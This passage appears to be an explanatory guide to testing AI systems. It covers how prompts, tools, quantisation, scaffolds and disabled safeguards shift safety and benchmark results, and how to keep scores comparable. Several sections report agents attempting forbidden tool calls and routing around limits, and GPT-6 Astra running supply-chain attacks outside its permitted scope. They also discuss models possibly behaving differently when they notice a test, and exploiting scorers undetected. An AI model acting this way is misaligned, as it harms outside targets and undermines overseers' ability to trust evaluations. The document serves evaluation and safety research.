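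The system prompt had a large effect. One version added no safety advice, one told the agent to verify authorisation, and one encouraged it to use every relevant tool. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied between these versions by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Two companies could therefore build agents on the same model and get very different safety records because they wrote different instructions.

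Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal information for all six models, but the agents attempted the calls just as often. A test that counts only completed harm would miss those attempts. According to *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), most safety audits treat blocked actions as harmless. In its experiments, models that followed the rules in text broke them when they had tools, and some agents worked out multi-step ways to get around a limit.

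One explanation is that tools fill the model's context with other material. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process both images and text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. It suggests that the model may lose track of the original request among the tools' output, or may concentrate on describing what the tools found. The bank could test the first possibility by repeating the customer's request just before the final answer and checking whether the model then refuses more often.

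However, agents are not always less safe than chat models. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared how models responded to identical harmful requests with and without scaffolds for scientific work. Some scaffolds made the models comply more often, but one, CACTUS, had only a small effect. With another, STELLA, all four models complied about as often as they did alone, or slightly less.

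### Quantisation, refusals and bias

A company may test the original model and then deploy a quantised version to save money. Quantisation often has little effect on capability, but its effect on refusals is uncertain even in direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews audits in which the effect on refusals was positive for some models and methods and negative for others.

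The review also cites evidence that safety verdicts can differ between random seeds and temperatures, so testers need to run both versions repeatedly on the same requests, as in capability tests. It criticises earlier studies for not comparing quantisation with other errors of the same size in the weights. That comparison would help researchers explain the effect, but a company only needs to know how the version it deploys behaves.

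Results also depend on the type of question. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested increasingly compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Refusals of harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and multiple-choice bias scores all stayed close to those of the original. However, the open-ended answers became markedly more biased, and an independent judge found a stereotype in nearly a quarter of them. The size of the increase is uncertain because the full results rely on a single judge from the tested model's own family. In a smaller check, two independent judges largely agreed with each other, but their ratings did not correlate with that judge's.

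A good capability score is therefore not enough to approve a quantised model, and neither is a set of short refusal tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the point about capability scores in its title. Someone can also deliberately make a model behave differently across number formats or hardware, so passing a safety test on one inference stack does not show that the model is safe on another.

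### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The tested configuration may also have weaker protection than the product. In September 2026, AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity, and gave agents a security test inside a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use) against targets outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit.

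This is good evidence that Astra does not reliably stay within its limits and that the product's safety depends partly on its safeguards. But 29.2% is not the rate at which Astra would attack software when customers use it. If the classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks in this test, attacks would still succeed in 1.5% of runs, and if they stopped half, attacks would succeed in 14.6%. AISI's test can't show which figure is closer to the real rate. The real rate could also be higher than calculated, because a blocked agent may try another route.

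Other parts of the setup mattered too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A product in which a person answers "no" is a different configuration. AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites the system card's figures of 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 tasks. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra may well be safer than Sol in one kind of work and more dangerous in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does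 not establish reliability across settings.

Testing without safeguards is still useful, because some attackers will get past them. AISI says it turns classifiers off and allows internet access in its cyber tests to measure what models can do under the conditions available to a capable human attacker. After agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations, AISI acknowledged in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

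The same issue arose in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, again with their safeguards disabled, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (in Turkish) includes OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer model and that the released version has stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't change the finding about the model's capability. To support a claim that the product is safe, OpenAI would have to show how well the safeguards hold against someone trying to defeat them.

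A tester who can afford both kinds of test learns more than from either alone:

| | The agent causes harm | The agent causes no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The product depends on its safeguards, so they need their own tests | The model behaved well in these tests, but other prompts or tools could change that |
| Safeguards on | The product is unsafe in this situation | The product held up, but the model or the safeguards could be responsible |

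### Choosing configurations when testing all is impossible

Suppose the bank is considering two models, two number formats, three system prompts, four sets of tools and two levels of safeguards. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 configurations. A tester with money for about ten could proceed as follows.

1. List what customers can actually reach. This includes any backup model that takes over at busy times, any cheaper quantised version, and settings that a customer or administrator can change. Combinations that nobody can reach need no test.

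2. Trace the text that goes into each model call. A few dozen requests are enough to show whether the customer's full request and the safety instructions reach every sub-agent. Gringras recommends testing any model meant for agents in at least one scaffold that splits up its tasks. This is sensible for a developer who doesn't know what customers will build. If the bank's agent never splits a request, the money is better spent elsewhere.

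3. Test the most common configuration thoroughly, and put the same requests to the bare model. If the results differ, the developer's published safety scores are a poor guide to the product.

4. Change one choice at a time. Starting from the common configuration, this takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 further configurations. It misses effects that appear only in combination, so the tenth should combine the riskiest options, such as the most powerful tools, the prompt that most encourages their use and the weakest safeguards.

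5. Move runs to where mistakes would be most costly. An agent that can transfer money deserves more tests than one that can only read a balance, even if fewer customers use it. AISI offers an open-source tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable enough.

6. Count attempts as well as completed harm, and don't read too much into a clean result. If an agent takes no harmful action in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs it could be 1%, and getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Even then, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

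7. Set a separate limit for each behaviour before seeing the results, and apply it in every configuration. With an average, fewer unnecessary refusals could make up for more leaked records. The worst of ten results may be partly bad luck, so the tester should repeat it with new requests before drawing a conclusion, and hold back that configuration in the meantime.

8. Switch off what nobody has tested. If the bank has no results for the quantised model with payment tools, it can route payment requests to the version it did test, or require an employee to approve each transfer.

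## Keeping results valid as systems change

A test result can become outdated even if the model's weights don't change. Someone may release a better scaffold, the provider may change its chips or software, or the benchmark's maintainers may revise the tasks or scoring. The test itself may need rebuilding when a new kind of system appears that its designers did not plan for.

### The age of published results

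Many results are out of date when they are published. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one on the market at the time of the test. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The index sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

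The median gap was 10.45 points, based on the 12,668 papers whose model had a score on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 14 to 15 points a year, so the gap is worth eight or nine months. (Starace cites 10.85 points for 4,766 papers. The first number is in the abstract of *Frontier Lag* but not in its results, and the second counts the papers whose full text the researchers could read.)

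This estimate depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the full texts gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the other tests took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. The 746 papers that stated a date and had a usable score were only 3.52 points behind, or about three months. Perhaps most tests take place nearly a year before publication, or perhaps researchers who report the date tend to choose newer models.

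The gap on the day of publication matters more to a reader, and it hardly depends on the guess. It was about 14.8 points, or roughly a year. The scaffolds and serving software will also have changed in that year, and the reader often can't tell which ones the authors used. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts disclosed whether it was on.

### New releases of a scaffold

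Scaffolds can change every few days. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Two established programming tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged 0.8 and 0.6. The four busiest scaffolds had 13 to 28 times as many releases as the established tools.

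The release counts probably include many preview builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but the paper mentions only about 44 ordinary versions, or 1.5 a week. That is a new version about every five days, roughly twice the rate of VS Code. Most coding agents also update themselves or prompt the user to update, so a test that runs for a week could start with one scaffold and finish with another.

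To test the effect of updates, the researchers ran the model Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server with 35 successive versions of Qwen Code. Each version made two attempts at 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, but average token use rose from 391,000 per task in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the two runs of each version agreed closely enough to rule out chance as the cause of the fluctuations. This goes too far. The two runs had different outcomes on 12.3% of the tasks, so the standard error of a version's average is

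√(0.123 / 2 / 100) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. If all 35 versions were equally good, the best and worst would still be about 10 points apart on average. The measured gap was 16 points, so some versions probably were better than others, but a change of a few points from one version to the next could easily be noise. The test also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have held back the later versions because they needed more turns.

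Some updates clearly affected token use. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools for the agent. Both versions solved 26% of the tasks, but 0.1.5 used 52% more tokens per task. The change had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved.

An old score becomes too low when someone finds a better scaffold, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The experiment shows that the existence of newer versions isn't enough to make a score too low, though it covers only one scaffold and one model.

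Changes at the provider can alter a test's results even when the scaffold stays at one version. Azure's score for gpt-oss-120b, for example, jumped when Microsoft corrected its serving software. Ben Sghaier and colleagues avoided this problem by hosting an open model themselves with a fixed version of vLLM, which is impossible with a closed model.

### Breaks in a series of results

Improving a test can make its old and new scores incomparable. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, execution environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, and scores rose significantly. A graph that joined the old results to the new ones would have shown a jump in February that did not come from better models.

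To handle the break, Epoch reran key models and left the older results off its default graph. It changed the benchmark's version number from 1 to 2.0.0, while later changes that it did not expect to affect scores, such as a software library update, changed only the last digit. Readers can use the version number to see which results are comparable. But Epoch changed three things at once, so readers can't tell from the log how much each contributed to the improvement.

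Developers' own results for this benchmark also differ in method. Epoch notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Omitting a few tasks usually has little effect on the score. Epoch leaves out 16, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of those. For GPT-5 mini, leaving them out changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Differences in scaffolds and limits are much more likely to cause large gaps in such tables.

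METR's time horizon measurements have had two breaks in continuity, of different kinds. In January 2026, METR replaced its original measurements with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

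METR ran three models on the new tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to find out whether the software affected the results. The estimated time horizon for o3 was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, and the estimates for the other two models also differed very little. Most of the difference between the old and new estimates therefore came from the change in tasks and from random variation between runs. Estimates generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

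The second break required no new runs. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is 8 hours when β is 1 and 9.3 hours when β is 0.9. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected early models less.

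Time horizon estimates for strong models are especially sensitive to such choices because these models fail few of the suite's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7.2 hours when METR left out the public ones, which make up about 15% of the suite. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

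*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. Human judging adds a new source of drift, because the standard may change when the judges change. Having the judges of new answers also mark some old ones, without knowing the original marks, would reveal this.

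### Linking old scores to new ones

A tester who revises a benchmark often has scores for models that she can no longer run. *Linking* estimates what those models would score on the new setup. She runs a few older models on both setups and adds their average score change to the old scores of the missing models.

Suppose she has three models available and is considering two possible upgrades:

| | Old setup | Upgrade X | Shift | Upgrade Y | Shift |
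|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 38% | +8 | 32% | +2 |
| Model B | 45% | 54% | +9 | 53% | +8 |
| Model C | 60% | 67% | +7 | 80% | +20 |
| Average | 45% | 53% | +8 | 55% | +10 |

If the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 points, each shift has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. The three shifts under upgrade X differ by no more than this noise would produce. A retired model that scored 50% on the old setup would therefore score about 58% on the new one. The 95% interval extends

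1.96 × 2.1 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 4.8 points

to each side. The 1 under the root stands for noise in the retired model's own two scores, and the 1/3 for noise in the average shift of the other three models.

Linking fails under upgrade Y because the models' scores shift by very different amounts. The average shift is 10 points, but applying it would make model A's score 8 points too high and model C's 10 points too low. The shifts have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, far more than noise can explain. Because that estimate comes from only three models, the 95% interval for the retired model extends about 45 points to each side. The tester should start a new series and leave the retired model out of it.

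The tester might notice that stronger models gained more from upgrade Y and try to predict the missing model's shift from its old score. Three models are too few to check such a rule, and the developer may matter more than the score. In Starace's experiment on the harder GAIA questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. A link based only on Claude models would have given the wrong shift for the other two. The models used for linking should therefore include some from the missing model's developer. The tester can also leave out one available model, predict its new score from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual score.

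METR's revision shows how uneven real shifts can be:

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

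(These values come from January and don't include the March correction.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an original time horizon of 122 minutes but no value in the January table. Applying the average proportional change for the five newest models would give it about 150 minutes, and applying their individual changes would give 131 to 189 minutes. Including the two versions of GPT-4 would lower the bottom of that range to 52 minutes. A single conversion factor may work roughly for models of similar strength, but not for the whole series.

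METR did not rescale its oldest results. For the trend since 2019, it combined the new values with the original ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. This match is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because both versions use the same values for the three oldest models, which strongly affect the slope. If the new tasks had lowered those models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the combined trend would have been steeper.

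The unit of measurement may explain part of the unevenness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's results without assuming that a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small change in a model's success rate can change its time horizon a lot in that range. Both versions of GPT-4 fall within it. This can't explain GPT-5's large rise, because its horizon was well above 30 minutes. The finding does suggest linking the success rates first and converting them to time afterwards.

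All these methods need old models that still run. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A tester that keeps a few open models, with the serving software it used for them, will always have models for linking old results to new ones. Open models can't fully represent closed ones, so closed models are also worth rerunning on any planned new setup before their developers withdraw them.

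### When a new kind of system breaks the test

A test procedure contains assumptions that nobody notices until a model violates one.

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can use tools in the standard way | METR's time horizons | Models from before tool calling |
| The software counts every token | Epoch's token limits on SWE-bench | Reasoning tokens that the provider reports differently |
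| The visible history is all the model needs | ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard scaffold | Models that rely on their earlier private reasoning |
| Each attempt starts afresh | METR's repeated runs | Memory that lasts from one attempt to the next |
| The transcript shows how the agent got its result | METR's checks for cheating | Reasoning that the tester can't read |

The first three assumptions have already failed. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on Time Horizon 1.1, and one reason it gives for leaving models out is that these would need large changes to the tool-calling scaffold. A tester could write a special scaffold for them, but then both the model and the scaffold would differ between tests. In February 2026, Epoch fixed software that had miscounted the reasoning tokens of Google's models. Until then, the same nominal token limit may not have allowed the same number of tokens for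 every company's models. Astra did much worse when the scaffold discarded its private reasoning.

The last two assumptions matter for systems that learn or reason in new ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. If an agent could keep notes from its first run, its sixth score would reflect both its initial ability and what it had learned. Averaging the six scores would mix the two, and the usual error formulas would no longer apply because the runs would not be independent. This is realistic, since Lin and colleagues' scaffold already had a long-term memory. The tester has to erase the memory between runs to measure a fresh agent, but if she wants to measure one that learns on the job, she should keep the memory, report the score for each attempt separately and repeat the whole sequence with new agents.

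METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and people then review the suspicious runs. If a developer hides the model's reasoning, or if a future system doesn't reason in words, the reviewers can see only the agent's commands and their results. They could still see an agent open a file that contains the answers, but they would find it harder to tell a plan to exploit the scorer from an honest mistake. A finding of no cheating would be weaker evidence than the same finding for a model with readable reasoning, even if METR followed the same procedure for both.

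### When to test again

Several events justify a new test of an unchanged model:

- The scaffold starts to handle the history differently or changes how it communicates with the model. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' data, changes to these two parts were the most likely to accompany worse results, while changes to security features were mostly harmless. This is a correlation in one project, but it helps a tester decide which release notes to read closely.
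- The provider, serving software, chips or number format changes.
- The benchmark's maintainers revise its tasks, limits or scoring. The tester then has to rerun the older models she wants to keep in the comparison.
- The system gains a feature that violates one of the test's assumptions. Repeating the old procedure would not help here until the tester has adapted it.

Some changes come without notice, so a tester also needs to run a short check at regular intervals. The size of the check limits how small a change it can detect. With 50 tasks and two runs each, as in the Qwen Code experiment, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a change would have to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Recording tokens per task needs no extra runs and may reveal a change sooner, as it would have done with version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code.

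Whether a change calls for a full test depends on what the result is used for. A safety team that has judged a model to be below a danger threshold can ignore an update that only makes the agent worse, but it has to test again if a new scaffold might add more capability than its safety margin allowed for. The EU's Code of Practice similarly implies that once a developer releases a much better scaffold for an existing model, a test with the old scaffold no longer matches the expected use, even though the weights are the same.

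A researcher who compares two models has to rerun both when the setup changes, since the new setup may help one more than the other. A bank that has deployed an agent can't ignore changes that make the agent worse, because they will affect its customers. The bank can turn off automatic updates, test each new version before switching, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

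## Measures that depend less on the architecture

Retesting after every change of chip, provider or scaffold is expensive, so a measure that these changes hardly affect would be valuable. A strictly architecture-independent test would give a model the same score on every system, but most tests can't do this. For example, an agent that runs out of memory on one machine and finishes on another will get different scores, however careful the scoring. A weaker requirement is that models keep the same ranking on every system, which the HAL data supported for some benchmarks and contradicted for others.

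A test could also come with a known bound on how far a change of system can move any model's score. If the bound is 3 points, two models more than 6 points apart will always keep their order. The bound has to be small, because a guarantee of "within 40 points" could be true and too loose to be useful.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a theoretical definition of intelligence meant to apply to any machine. In its framework, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. Chess games, puzzles and exams fit the same pattern.

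They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
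- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents over a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since it can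 only play chess, and chess gets little weight because it takes a long program to describe. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher.

The formula has no terms for chips, tokens or scaffolds, so in one sense it is independent of the architecture. But π is the complete agent, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents, each with its own value, and the formula can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It also can't serve directly as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

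### Why the choice of reference machine matters

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Theorists call this abstract computer the reference machine, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much it matters. For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

The proof relies on U′ being universal, which means it can run some program q that imitates U. Putting q in front of the shortest program for x on U gives a program for x on U′, so K_U′(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of q. The same argument works with U and U′ swapped, and c is the length of the longer of the two imitation programs.

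The constant matters little for large objects. If x has a complexity of a million bits, a constant of 1,000 bits changes it by at most 0.1%. But universal intelligence gives most of its weight to the environments with the shortest programs, where the constant can be larger than the complexity K itself. A difference of c bits in K also changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits.

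Suppose only two environments have any appreciable weight. On machine U, the first takes 10 bits and the second takes 15, so the first counts 32 times as much. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. Their weighted averages are 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. If the first environment takes 15 bits and the second takes 10 on machine U′, the averages swap and B looks far more intelligent. The ranking reverses even though the theorem holds, since no complexity changed by more than 5 bits.

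Legg and Hutter acknowledge that agents' relative intelligence can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad an unlucky or malicious choice of weights could be. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible value on its own reference machine. They constructed an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight and all the others share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. The same construction works against any agent whose first action is known in advance.

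The choice of weights can just as easily make an agent score well. Leike and Hutter showed that for any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as desired to the highest possible value. Those weights favor an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from the strategy. For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which all agents get the same intelligence score. Its programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and since every string counts equally, the agent's choices make no difference on average.

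It is hard to write a rule that excludes these machines, even if they seem too absurd for anyone to choose. A tester could require that the chosen machine be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short program. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a machine of the kind that punishes departures needs only about 10 extra bits for this when its bias parameter is 0.001, so it could therefore meet this requirement. The tester could also require a short program in the other direction, but then she has to decide which machine is the ordinary one, which is the original problem. Leike and Hutter also discuss an earlier attempt to find a natural machine mathematically, which failed because the required solution doesn't exist.

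Despite this, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and used each as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so they get more weight without a separate weighting step. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with all rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They also discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. These are sensible judgement calls. The choice of reference machine also affects the test. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to those based on logical rules. Choosing a reference machine is therefore much like choosing a benchmark,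 and the theory doesn't remove the need to justify the choice.

### Separating model ability from scaffold ability

Statisticians have a more modest approach, which is to estimate the effect of the scaffold and subtract it. *Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need marks on one scale. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted it to coding agents by splitting the ability in two:

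ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + s − d

Here p is the chance of success, m the model's ability, s the scaffold's ability and d the difficulty of the task. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is 73% and −1 when p is 27%.

Take a task with a difficulty of 1:

| | Scaffold X (s = 0) | Scaffold Y (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (m = 1.0) | 50% | 69% |
| Model B (m = 0.5) | 38% | 57% |

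Scaffold Y adds about 19 points for both models, and A leads in both scaffolds. On an easy task with a difficulty of −2, Y raises A's chance of success only from 95% to 98%. In this formula Y adds 0.8 to the log-odds in both cases, though a tester who looked only at percentages might conclude that it helps mainly on hard tasks. Some apparent interactions in a table of pass rates therefore disappear on the log-odds scale.

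A real interaction doesn't. Suppose B's developer trained it inside scaffold Y, which adds another 0.8 for that pairing alone. B's chance in Y is then 75%, and it overtakes A there. The formula has no term for this, so the best it can do is spread the error over all four combinations:

| | Actual chance | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| A in X | 50% | 45% |
| A in Y | 69% | 73% |
| B in X | 38% | 43% |
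| B in Y | 75% | 71% |

Every prediction is within 5 points, but the fit puts A ahead in both scaffolds, so someone using it to choose a model for scaffold Y would choose the wrong one.

### How well the additive formula fits

Ge and colleagues fitted their formula to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. Few combinations of model and scaffold appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many individual models and scaffolds do, so the formula can put all four benchmarks on one scale.

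To test it, they hid the results of some agents and predicted them from the results of other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 0.930. Predicting every agent's result from the task's average pass rate scored 0.852, and a version fitted to all the data, including the hidden results, scored 0.949. The figures for Terminal-Bench were similar.

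This is good evidence that the formula can predict results for untested combinations, but much weaker evidence that interactions are unimportant. Model abilities range from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a range that wide, almost any reasonable formula will get most comparisons right, and one that misjudges the order of two leading models would lose very little accuracy. When Ge and colleagues tried other ways of combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified, using only the larger one scored 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum. A version that allowed some models to be more sensitive to scaffolds than others also scored 0.939, which counts slightly against that kind of interaction but doesn't rule out a special advantage for one model in one scaffold.

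The estimates of scaffold ability need particular caution. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, so the data can't show whether a good result came from the scaffold or from an unusually good match with the one model it was tested with. Claude Code gets a low value of −0.7, based entirely on Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. But in Zhang and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Pro, the same model did better in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. A single number for a scaffold's ability can't represent both results. In Ge and colleagues' data, SWE-bench Pro and GSO don't help compare scaffolds, because every model used the same one. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being additive as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

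Zhang and colleagues proposed this type of analysis as an outside check on their claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. Whether the estimates support that claim depends on which models are compared. Model abilities span 8.7 units across all the models but only about 1 unit across the top five. Scaffolds span about 2.6 units, excluding one very weak outlier, although poorly measured scaffolds probably inflate this range.

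Testing each scaffold with several models on the same tasks would give better data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this for scientific agents with a framework called Corral, which varies the model and scaffold independently. Leaderboards rarely do this because each company submits the combination it wants to promote.

Despite its faults, the formula can save money. Before a new combination attempts any task, the sum of its two abilities gives an estimate with an average error of 0.79. This error is large, equivalent to the difference between success rates of 50% and 69%, but a tester who picks tasks at random needs about ten of them to do as well. The tester can then use the estimate to choose tasks that the agent has roughly an even chance of solving, which are the most informative. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer gives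 an advantage.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and provider. A faulty endpoint therefore doesn't lower a model's score if the data also include a good one. However, a model with many recorded runs has more chances of a lucky score, and a model that nobody has tested in a good setup still scores too low.

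### Does a task's difficulty change with the scaffold?

The additive formula also assumes that a better scaffold makes every task easier by the same amount. This is false for a web browser, which helps with questions that need a search but not with arithmetic. Testers can check for this problem with the method exam designers use when they suspect that a question is unfairly hard for one group of students.

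Suppose one model attempts a task 40 times in each of two scaffolds and succeeds 20 times in both. On the other tasks, its log-odds are 0.8 higher in the second scaffold. The task has therefore become 0.8 harder relative to the rest. The standard error of this comparison is roughly the square root of the sum of 1/successes and 1/failures for both scaffolds:

√(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.45

The shift is 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100 attempts in each scaffold, the same shift would be 2.8 standard errors. That still isn't enough for a tester who checks 100 tasks, because some will show large shifts by chance. She needs about 3.5 standard errors to keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%, and that takes about 150 attempts per task in each scaffold.

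Few people have the resources to do this. A more practical method is to sort the tasks before seeing the results, for example into those that need a browser and those that don't, and then compare the groups. This shows only how the groups changed relative to each other. The comparison would look the same whether half the tasks became easier and the rest stayed the same, or half stayed the same and the rest became harder.

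### Human time, money and energy

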